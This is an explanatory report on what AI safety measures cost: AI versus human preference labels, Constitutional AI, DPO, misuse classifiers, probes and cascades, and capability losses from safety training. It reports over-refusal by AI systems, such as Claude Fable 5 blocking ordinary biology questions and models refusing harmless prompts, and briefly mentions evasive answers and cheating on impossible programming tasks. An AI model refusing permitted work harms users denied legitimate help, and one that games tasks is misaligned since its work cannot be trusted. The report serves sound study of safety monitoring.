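Lee and colleagues also tested whether AI labels produce models as good as those trained on human labels. They trained versions of PaLM 2 Extra Small, a Google model, on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task, they trained one version on existing human labels and another on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 Large. Human evaluators then judged the results against a baseline model trained without reinforcement learning.

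| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers: preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful answers, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Share of answers judged harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Share judged harmless, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

For summaries and helpful answers, the small differences between AI and human labels could easily be due to chance. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they liked them equally. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and evaluators tend to prefer longer ones. Adjusting for length removes more than half of the apparent gain over the baseline for summaries, but it hardly changes the comparison between AI and human labels.

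The AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness. That result is harder to interpret, because a model that refused every request would score 100%, and the evaluators on this task did not rate helpfulness.

When a much smaller labeller, PaLM 2 Extra Small, provided the labels for summaries, evaluators preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large labeller. Adjusted for length, both figures were 59%. Yet the small labeller had agreed with human labels only 63% of the time, compared with 78% for the large one.

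The experiment is good evidence that AI labels could replace human ones for short texts that an ordinary reader can judge. It is weaker evidence for long legal or medical answers. Human evaluators also made the final judgement, so mistakes that people tend to miss would not have counted against either model.

### Do AI labels copy the labeller's errors?

The main objection to AI labels is that the labelling model passes on its own mistakes. If it fails to recognise a certain kind of dangerous chemistry question, it will mislabel nearly every such case, and the model trained on those labels will learn to make the same errors.

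Human labellers make plenty of mistakes too, but different people often make different ones. Manning, the publisher of Nathan Lambert's RLHF textbook, describes human labels as noisy with little bias, and AI labels as consistent with a lot of bias. Noise is easier to deal with than bias. If three workers each pick the better answer 73% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right 82% of the time. A reward model benefits similarly from training on thousands of labels by different people.

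Asking one AI model repeatedly does not give the same benefit. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large write 16 explanations for each judgement and averaged the verdicts, but its agreement with human labels fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%. They suspect that the randomness needed to vary the explanations made them worse.

They also found that the order of the answers biases AI labellers. When they swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position again 18% of the time, and nearly always favoured the first. PaLM 2 Extra Small did so 56% of the time and favoured the second. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduces this bias but doubles the cost of labelling. Manning notes that AI judges also tend to favour their own output, which swapping the order would not fix.

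One reply is that human labellers also share biases. Workers who labelled for Anthropic rewarded evasive answers, and the model learned to be evasive. Another is that AI labels produced equally good models in the tests above, even though reward models trained on them agreed less with people. For summaries, those reward models matched human preferences 74% of the time, compared with 79% for reward models trained on human labels. Errors in the labels therefore don't always make the final model worse.

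Neither reply addresses errors that both the labelling model and the human evaluators miss. To catch those, a developer needs better judges, such as specialists, but can use them sparingly. At the prices in the table, having people check 50,000 of a million pairs still keeps the total below a seventh of the cost of all-human labelling.

The best way to combine the two kinds of label is less clear. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both and found that it did no better than one trained on human labels alone. They suggest other arrangements, such as training on AI labels first and refining the model with human ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes newer work that combines many biased AI labels with a few high-quality human ones and proves that the combination can recover human preferences under certain conditions. According to Manning,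 developers often send hard or sensitive cases to people and use AI for most of the work.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic used both human and AI labels from the start. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced all the human labels for harmlessness with AI labels. People still set the standard through a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

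The training has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. It then criticises and rewrites its answer several times, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random. For example, a model that has explained how to get into a neighbour's wifi network rewrites its answer to advise against doing so. The researchers then train a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

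In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices become the preference labels, and the rest is the same as in RLHF. The researchers used 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human ones for helpfulness.

At the prices that Lee and colleagues later calculated, the AI comparisons would have cost about $10,000, and the same number of human comparisons about $122,000. These estimates are rough because the conversations differed in length from the Reddit posts. Anthropic's earlier dataset of 44,000 human comparisons of harmfulness would have cost about $29,000 at the same prices, so with AI feedback Anthropic could get four times as many labels for about a third of the money.

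Workers who compared the finished models found the one trained with AI labels less harmful than the one trained with human labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison was biased towards the AI labels. Anthropic had originally asked its labellers to choose the less harmful answer, which probably encouraged them to reward evasion. It later told the evaluators to prefer answers that explained the objection over answers that avoided the subject, so they penalised the human-trained model partly for following the old instructions. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap.

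Too much training on the AI labels also made the model respond harshly to people who asked harmful questions, or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reduced this by rewriting some principles, which took far less work than collecting new labels.

### Saving on the reward model or the labels

A developer can also save on the other steps of RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They started from a known result about the final step of RLHF. For any one prompt, and with the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible model satisfies

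$$\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $p_0(y)$ and $p^*(y)$ are the probabilities that the starting model and the best model write answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the answer's score, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the best model's probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

$Z$ is impractical to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels. The developer can therefore work out a score from the model in training itself. If that model writes answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$, the score is

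$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

and the training minimises the average, over all the labelled pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Training makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely than they were under the starting model.

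With direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer no longer has to train a reward model or generate new answers during training. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as RLHF. It needs just as many preference labels, so it doesn't reduce labelling costs. The saving in compute is also small for a large developer. Skipping InstructGPT's reinforcement learning entirely would have saved OpenAI compute equal to 1.6% of GPT-3's pre-training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) emphasises simpler code and more stable training, which are worth most to a small team.

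Training on automatically checkable answers removes the need for preference labels. A program scores the model by checking its maths answers against known solutions or running its code against tests. Much of the cost moves from labour to compute because the model has to make many attempts, though people may still have to write the problems and tests.

This method is less useful for safety because a simple program can't tell whether a model was right to refuse a request or careful enough with a suicidal user. Developers can have an AI model grade such answers against an expert's rubric, but that again relies on an AI judge.

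### What developers use now

Anthropic still uses human preference labels. Its September 2026 document on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that workers from outside platforms help with "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also reports that the training data included text generated by other models, and that post-training aimed to instil the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning but doesn't separate human labels from AI ones.

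The two documents show that a pioneer of AI feedback was still paying people to compare answers almost four years later, though neither shows how much of the work each kind of labeller does. The growth of the labelling companies suggests that other developers also still buy a lot of human judgement, though much of it now goes into expert tasks and rubrics.

### Price, speed or quality?

Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for developing Constitutional AI: to study how AI could help people supervise other AI systems, to train a model that was harmless without being evasive, to make its guiding principles easier to see, and to change the training goal without collecting new labels. They did not list the price of labels, although they mentioned that AI supervision may be more efficient. Anthropic added in *Claude's Constitution* (2023) that human labelling exposes workers to disturbing text,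 that workers struggle to keep up with complex answers, and that reviewing answers takes a lot of time and resources. Lee and colleagues put the expense of human labels first.

A company may prefer to describe a saving as a safety measure, so these statements can't settle whether cost drove the change. But the amounts support Anthropic's account. AI labels would save about $613,000 on a million comparisons, or 0.01% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Constitutional AI saved about $112,000, probably less than the cost of employing one of its researchers for a year. A frontier developer is unlikely to change how it trains its models for such sums alone.

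For a university or a small company, the same saving can determine whether it can run an experiment at all. In *Lecture 7* of his course on RLHF, Lambert explains that synthetic data lowered the price of post-training experiments and opened the field to people who could not afford human data. Price explains the switch much better for these groups.

Speed probably mattered more than cost to the large developers. If each comparison takes five minutes, a million would take 40 full-time workers about a year. A developer could hire more people, but it would have to find, train and check them, and repeat some of that work whenever it changed the instructions. An AI labeller can start on new instructions the same day. Anthropic spent about $33 million a day on compute for training, research and its own use in the first half of 2026. If waiting for labels wasted 2% of one day's compute, the loss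 would exceed what AI labels save on a million comparisons.

Delay is part of the alignment tax, so cost in that broader sense may well have driven the switch. But fast, cheap labels would have been of little use if they had been bad. Lambert argues that synthetic data only worked in post-training once models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. That seems too strict for harmlessness labels, since Anthropic published Constitutional AI before GPT-4's release. Still, weaker models had been able to produce cheap labels for years, and developers hadn't used them to replace people on any scale.

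Protecting workers from harmful text is a separate benefit from saving money, and most of it goes to people outside the company. OpenAI's contracts with Sama for labelling such text were worth only about $200,000, so avoiding this work would save a developer very little. Constitutional AI still exposed people to harmful text, because its prompts included 42,496 written by people who were trying to provoke a model and who saw its responses.

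The wish to supervise models that outperform people has even less to do with price. If no available worker can tell which of two proofs is correct, a higher wage won't help. An AI judge might, but according to Bai and colleagues, only if it becomes more capable along with the model and remains aligned. They also warn that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release a model that few people have observed closely.

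The growth in expert labelling is the best evidence that price alone does not determine whether developers replace human labels with AI feedback. An AI label costs 6 cents, compared with 67 cents for a crowdworker's comparison and $14 for a specialist's, so replacing specialists would save far more per comparison. Yet developers' spending on specialists has grown quickly, presumably because AI models could already do the crowdworker's job well but could not yet do the specialist's.

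## What does it cost to check every conversation for misuse?

Developers pay to check live conversations every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for a preference label only once. They run these checks because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still answers some of them, and a safety classifier gives developers a second chance to stop the answer. Most of the published evidence concerns a few severe kinds of misuse, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

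### Why a second model can double the bill

The simplest design is a separate safety classifier, usually a retrained language model. It has to process everything the customer sent as well as the answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this could double the cost if the classifier is about as capable as the model it guards.

Figures from Anthropic show where the doubling comes from. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, sampled 1,000 exchanges from the company's chatbot. The average request was 19,323 tokens long, presumably because it included attached documents and earlier parts of the conversation, and the average answer was only 607. Anthropic's list prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were then $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so the average exchange cost

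$$19{,}323 \times \frac{\$3}{1{,}000{,}000} + 607 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$0.067$$

A second copy of Sonnet that read the request and the answer and gave only a verdict would cost 6 cents, adding 89% to the cost of the exchange. If it also wrote out its reasoning, which took 483 tokens on average, the check would cost 6.7 cents, the same as the exchange itself.

Anthropic built two classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as Sonnet writes it and can stop it partway. At Haiku's price of 80 cents per million tokens read, the two classifiers cost 1.6 cents per exchange, just under 24% of the 6.7 cents charged for Sonnet. This agrees with the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues report. Because the estimate uses customer prices, it is a good guide to the computing power used only if Anthropic's profit margins on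 the two models were similar.

About 97% of the tokens that the classifiers process come from the request, so the cost of checking depends mostly on how much text customers send. It also depends on how good the classifier needs to be, since Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks than smaller ones trained on the same data.

For some content, OpenAI uses a check that takes more compute. Its Safety Reasoner is a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. Anthropic's classifiers took a similar share, because the 23.7% they added to compute is 19% of the new total.

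The Safety Reasoner costs more to run than an ordinary classifier, but updating its policy is cheaper. An ordinary classifier learns a policy from thousands of labelled examples, and the developer has to retrain it when the policy changes. With the Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can edit the policy without retraining. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict rules and a lot of compute, then adjusts both as it learns how people use the model.

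### Using signals the model already computes

A probe avoids most of the cost by reusing the guarded model's own work. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, which the system normally discards after use. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability that the text is harmful. The developer trains only $w$ and $b$ on examples of harmful and harmless conversations.

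Checking a conversation with a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe that uses all of these numbers needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

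A probe can do better than its size suggests because it uses the guarded model's internal representations of the text. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the guarded model. Retraining only the last layer of a copy of the guarded model, while sharing the rest of the computation, slightly outperformed a classifier that costs 25% as much as the guarded model. The paper puts the cost of a probe at 0.1% and of the retrained layer at 4.25%, but these numbers are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real ones secret.

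Probes also make it cheap to check for several kinds of misuse at once. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. If each needed a separate pass through the text, adding 23.7% to the cost of an answer, the four would add about 95%, while four probes would add almost nothing.

The main weakness of probes is that they generalise poorly to inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts often did badly on very long ones, and that unfamiliar kinds of input remained difficult. Training on long texts helped, but made training 22 times as expensive. They also designed probes that did nearly as well after training only on short texts. For a developer with many customers, either remedy may be worth its one-off cost. But each probe depends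 on one model's signals, so the developer has to train a new probe when it replaces that model.

### The cost of a cascade

A cascade combines the two designs. The probe screens every exchange and passes only the doubtful ones to a classifier, so the expected cost per exchange is

$$c = c_{\text{probe}} + q \times c_{\text{classifier}}$$

where $q$ is the share passed on.

OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a page on a marketplace for AI models, lists a small public version of OpenAI's safety model at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. Suppose it checks exchanges of the length that Sharma and colleagues found and writes 500 tokens of reasoning about each. Ignoring the text of the policy, one check costs

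$$19{,}930 \times \frac{\$0.075}{1{,}000{,}000} + 500 \times \frac{\$0.30}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$0.001645$$

Suppose also that the probe costs a ten-thousandth as much and passes on 5.5% of exchanges. Then

$$c \approx \$0.00000016 + 0.055 \times \$0.001645 \approx \$0.000091$$

The cost for a million exchanges depends almost entirely on $q$:

| Arrangement | Cost per million exchanges |
|---|---|
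| The classifier checks everything | $1,645 |
| The probe passes on 10% | $165 |
| The probe passes on 5.5% | $91 |
| The probe passes on 2% | $33 |
| The probe works alone | $0.16 |

Halving the price of the probe would save 8 cents, while halving $q$ would nearly halve the bill. But the classifier doesn't check exchanges that the probe clears, so a developer that lowers $q$ to save money runs a greater risk of missing harmful ones.

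A cascade can also use a small classifier as its first stage, but this saves much less. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the cascade saves money only if the first stage passes on fewer than two thirds of exchanges. Even if it passes on only 10%, the total is 43% of the cost of checking everything with the second stage.

### How much Anthropic and Google saved

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They express the computing cost relative to a version of the 2025 design:

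| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design: separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that checks the request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system costs about a fortieth as much as the second, the comparison that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues emphasise, and about one twenty-ninth as much as the 2025 design. Since the 2025 design added 23.7% to the cost of inference, the new one should add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

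Switching from one classifier to a cascade of two cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. A newer classifier model and a more efficient way of running it account for a factor of 3, and the cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

Replacing the small classifier with a probe saved much more. The small classifier had to process every exchange and accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost, and the probe removed nearly all of that. The share of exchanges passed to the larger classifier also fell, from about 10% to 5.5%. Together, these changes explain the final figure:

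$$27.8 \times 0.23 \times 0.55 \approx 3.5$$

Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. A check that added 23.7% to that would have cost $564 million, and one that added 1% would have cost $24 million. The actual saving from using the cheaper check is probably less than the $540 million difference, because the classifiers don't have to run on every model.

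The evidence for fewer refusals is weaker. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures were measured differently. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or only about 19 conversations. The 0.05% comes from a month in which Anthropic ran the new system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the table, which gives a closer comparison, the final system had about a third fewer refusals than the 2025 design but slightly more than the cascade of two classifiers.

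Google DeepMind reached a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues compared probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as a classifier. Their best probes made about as many errors as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade of a probe and Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error were wide enough that more data could change the ranking.

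They also report that the cascade was most accurate when the probe passed on about 8% of requests. If those requests were of average length, the cascade would cost about a twelfth as much as sending everything to Flash, by the formula. The 50-fold saving must therefore come from passing on a smaller share of requests, or shorter ones.

Drawing on this research, Google has since added probes to the public versions of Gemini. Two competitors now use much the same arrangement, which is better evidence that it works in practice than either company's account of its own tests.

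### What customers pay

Customers bear some of the burden of misuse checks even when the developer doesn't charge for them, most visibly through false refusals, when the system refuses a harmless request.

False refusals matter so much because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer handles a billion exchanges a month and one in 100,000 is dangerous, or 10,000 in total. A system that refuses 0.05% of all traffic would refuse 500,000 exchanges, and at least 490,000 of those refusals would be mistakes.

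When Kramár and colleagues at Google chose how sensitive to make their probes, they gave the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. They gave false alarms on legitimate questions about computer security only a twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary traffic. Security professionals may therefore face far more interruptions than other customers.

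Developers lose fairly little revenue directly from refusals. Anthropic's revenue was about $6.80 per dollar of serving costs. If every refusal lost it the average revenue from an exchange, a refusal rate of 0.05% would cost about a third of a cent per dollar of serving costs, compared with about one cent for the compute. At the 2025 figures, the refusals would cost 2.6 cents and the compute 23.7 cents. The loss from refusals would be much greater if frustrated customers left.

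Some users are also refused more often than the average. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, so a chemist could run into the filter every day even though most customers never see it.

Claude Fable 5 shows how large this problem can become. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 5% of sessions, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Those sessions would switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. An immunologist soon complained that standard cancer terminology set off the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set them off the day after launch.

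In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It did this by rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and updating the training data, according to Punto Informatico. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

Cheap compute did not prevent false alarms, because they depend on where the developer sets the boundary between allowed and prohibited use and how well the classifier can apply it. Correcting them took skilled labour. A false alarm does less harm if the developer switches the customer to a weaker model instead of refusing the request, since the customer still gets an answer.

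Delay is easier to avoid. A small classifier can check a request while the main model is starting to process it, and a probe produces its score along with the answer. A cascade delays only the exchanges it passes to the next stage. OpenAI sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner in the background and intervenes if it detects something unsafe, so the customer doesn't have to wait but may see some harmful text before the system stops it.

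Checks can also reduce customers' privacy. A developer could score a conversation and then delete it, but it would have less material for investigating suspected misuse or correcting the classifier's mistakes. If it keeps conversations for these purposes, customers risk having them leaked or read by a stranger. For a hospital or a law firm, that risk could matter more than the price of the check.

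Developers can spend money to reduce this burden. Anthropic got harmless training examples for its 2025 classifiers from contractors instead of from customers' conversations, although it used a sample of those conversations to measure refusals. Google removed personal information from the user traffic in its experiments. The developer pays for either approach, while its customers get most of the benefit.

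### Did cost decide whether developers used these checks?

Cost guided Anthropic's redesign of its classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set out to make them cheaper, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that the 2025 system's computing cost and refusal rate limited its use. The possible saving is also large enough to matter to a company of Anthropic's size, unlike the saving from AI preference labels.

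Anthropic had already deployed the expensive kind of check with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about six months before it began testing the cheap version on real traffic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards, which included classifiers on both requests and answers. The company's safety policy requires them for models that could substantially help someone make weapons, and it adopted them for Opus 4 as a precaution. Anthropic described the extra compute as moderate. The increase may have been below 23.7%, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model, and Opus 4 cost more to run than the Sonnet model in the earlier study.

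OpenAI also devoted up to 16% of compute to safety reasoning. It argues that the flexibility of this approach sometimes more than justifies the extra compute and delay. Both companies accepted a substantial alignment tax where they thought the danger was serious, so cost seems to have influenced how they checked conversations more than whether they did.

Anthropic's redesign first replaced the separate checks with one that examined the request and answer together, which caught more attacks but raised the computing cost by 50%. The cascade and the probe then brought the cost down. In tests, the final system was the hardest of the four to get past. The researchers wanted both better protection and a lower bill, and we can't tell from the timing which mattered more to them.

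Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of the chatbot's traffic, which they considered impractical. By the calculation above, it would also have added about 89% to the cost of inference, because they had built its classifiers from the same Sonnet model that they were guarding. For the next version they switched to the smaller Haiku model, gave the classifiers many more examples of harmless text, and changed how readily the classifiers blocked an exchange. The cost of compute could have kept the prototype out of the product, but the refusals would have done so whatever the check cost, because no company could sell a chatbot that turned away nearly half of its users' requests.

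Cost may have had more effect on which models got the checks. Anthropic introduced them on Opus 4, and its policy did not require them for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a low-priced model with a thin profit margin, a check that adds 1% is much easier to justify than one that adds 24%. Anthropic tested the new system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which is consistent with cost being a factor. But newer models are also more capable and may need the protection more.

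## Does safety training make models less capable, and are costlier methods passed over?

Safety training changes a model's parameters, so it can damage abilities unrelated to safety, whereas adding a safety classifier leaves the model itself unchanged. Measured losses from safety training range from none to about half of a model's reasoning score, and much of the difference seems to come from how researchers did the training.

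### What InstructGPT lost, and the remedy

When OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with RLHF, the model got worse at several standard tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives these scores for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
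| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

OpenAI's remedy was to mix pre-training text back in during reinforcement learning, training the model on eight pieces of it for every answer the model wrote. This worked less well when the prompts had no worked examples. The model then scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model, even to a hundred times its usual value, did not restore the scores.

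Mixing in the text doubled the training time, so it accounted for about half the compute used for reinforcement learning, or 0.8% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3. That is about $6,000 at the chip prices used in earlier sections. In preliminary tests, people gave better ratings when OpenAI used 32 pieces of text per answer, but training then took several times as long, so OpenAI settled on eight. Cost therefore affected how much text OpenAI mixed in, even at these low prices.

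Few customers would have noticed the losses, because such tests mostly measure classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers used the models for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. InstructGPT was slightly worse at translating French, but on customers' own prompts labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so most customers got a better product.

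Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found a remedy that needs no extra training. They applied RLHF to OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. They compared several ways of limiting the damage, and the best trade-off generally came from averaging the model's parameters before and after RLHF:

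$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

If a parameter was 0.10 before RLHF and 0.30 after it, an equal average ($\alpha = 0.5$) sets it to 0.20. Averaging parameters beat mixing pre-training text into RLHF on two of three benchmarks, even when the researchers used four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data.

A refined version, which averages different layers in different proportions, improved every score that Lin and colleagues report for Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to GPT-4's own 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%. They acknowledge that some of the alignment tax remained.

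### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can lose much more capability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. Each refusal followed a short, fixed thought in one version and a long chain of reasoning in the other.

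| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short thoughts | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model much safer but wiped out everything it had gained from reasoning training. This alignment tax was large even though the safety training took only ten minutes on eight chips, which would cost less than $3 at $2 per chip-hour.

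The size of the loss also depended on the model. With the long-reasoning data, one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 1 point on a test of graduate-level science, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly.

The experiment probably overstates what a careful developer would lose, because the safety stage contained only harmful questions and nothing to maintain the model's reasoning. The measure of harm is also strict. For example, Huang and colleagues treat a request for a Spanish swear word as harmful.

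Later researchers have tried to protect reasoning during safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites research that found a better trade-off between safety and reasoning when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning, so short reasoning is not always the problem.

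Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together and change any safety update that would harm reasoning. Let $g_s$ be the change to the parameters that most improves safety, and $g_r$ the change that most improves reasoning. If the two conflict, the method uses

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

which removes the part of the safety update that points against reasoning. Suppose a model had only two parameters, with $g_s = (1, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 1)$. The corrected update is $(1, 0)$, which keeps the harmless half of the safety update and drops the rest. The correction is exact only for very small updates, so some loss can build up over many steps.

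Sun and colleagues tested the method on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the one with 7 billion parameters, it raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8 and lowered the average on general tests by 0.7 points. Five rival methods lowered the general average by 2.0 to 5.6 points and improved safety less. The general average rose slightly for two other models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The method's losses are small, but they don't support the paper's claim to have effectively eliminated the tax.

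The 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate also rose from 4.7% to 47.7% on three sets of harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Training on more harmless examples reduced the rate to 22.3%, but the 0.7-point loss was measured on the version that refused 47.7%. Tests of only maths, coding and general knowledge don't detect this problem, because their questions rarely look dangerous.

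Counting refusals misses some of the helpfulness that models lose through safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* compared four open models with copies edited to remove their tendency to refuse, using harmless but sensitive prompts in six languages. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The loss was usually larger in other languages than in English, and on two of the three prompt sets refusals explained little of that gap. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred one because it gave more practical or complete information. The edited copies are a stand-in for models that never had safety training, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

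AI agents, which take actions with software tools, face a different trade-off, between safety and helpfulness. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on simulated tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible, and a safe agent must infer that it shouldn't delete important files. The safer the training made the models, the less helpful they became, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training for both goals at once produced another point on the same line.

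But the trade-off does not seem to be built into the tasks. The training data included attempts that scored well on both safety and helpfulness, for example by gathering information and then giving the user clear options. Across those attempts, the two scores were almost uncorrelated. The models could have learned to be both safe and helpful but didn't, so a better training method might reduce the trade-off.

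### When safety training costs little or improves the product

OpenAI has reported broad gains from mixing a little safety data into ordinary training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations from twelve fields, such as medicine, law and business. The training rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They trained a baseline model with the same compute on only the standard data.

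The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and beneficial behaviour and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. The swap added no training compute, but the model missed whatever it would have learned from the standard data that was replaced. The tests don't measure that loss because they don't assess general ability.

Some of the gains would also interest customers who don't care about AI safety. The model scored higher on medical questions graded with doctors' rubrics. Another version, whose 5% consisted only of health conversations, cheated less on impossible programming tasks, which would matter to anyone paying for working software. Its score for honest behaviour on those tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

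OpenAI has a commercial interest in reporting good results, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without its models and training data. Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence that it helps to teach safety alongside other skills, instead of adding a batch of refusals at the end as Huang and colleagues did. After safety training without reasoning problems, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 on a maths test and 30.1 on a coding test. Adding reasoning problems raised only the coding score, to 32.5. Also correcting the conflicting updates raised the scores to 93.1 in maths and 33.7 in coding.

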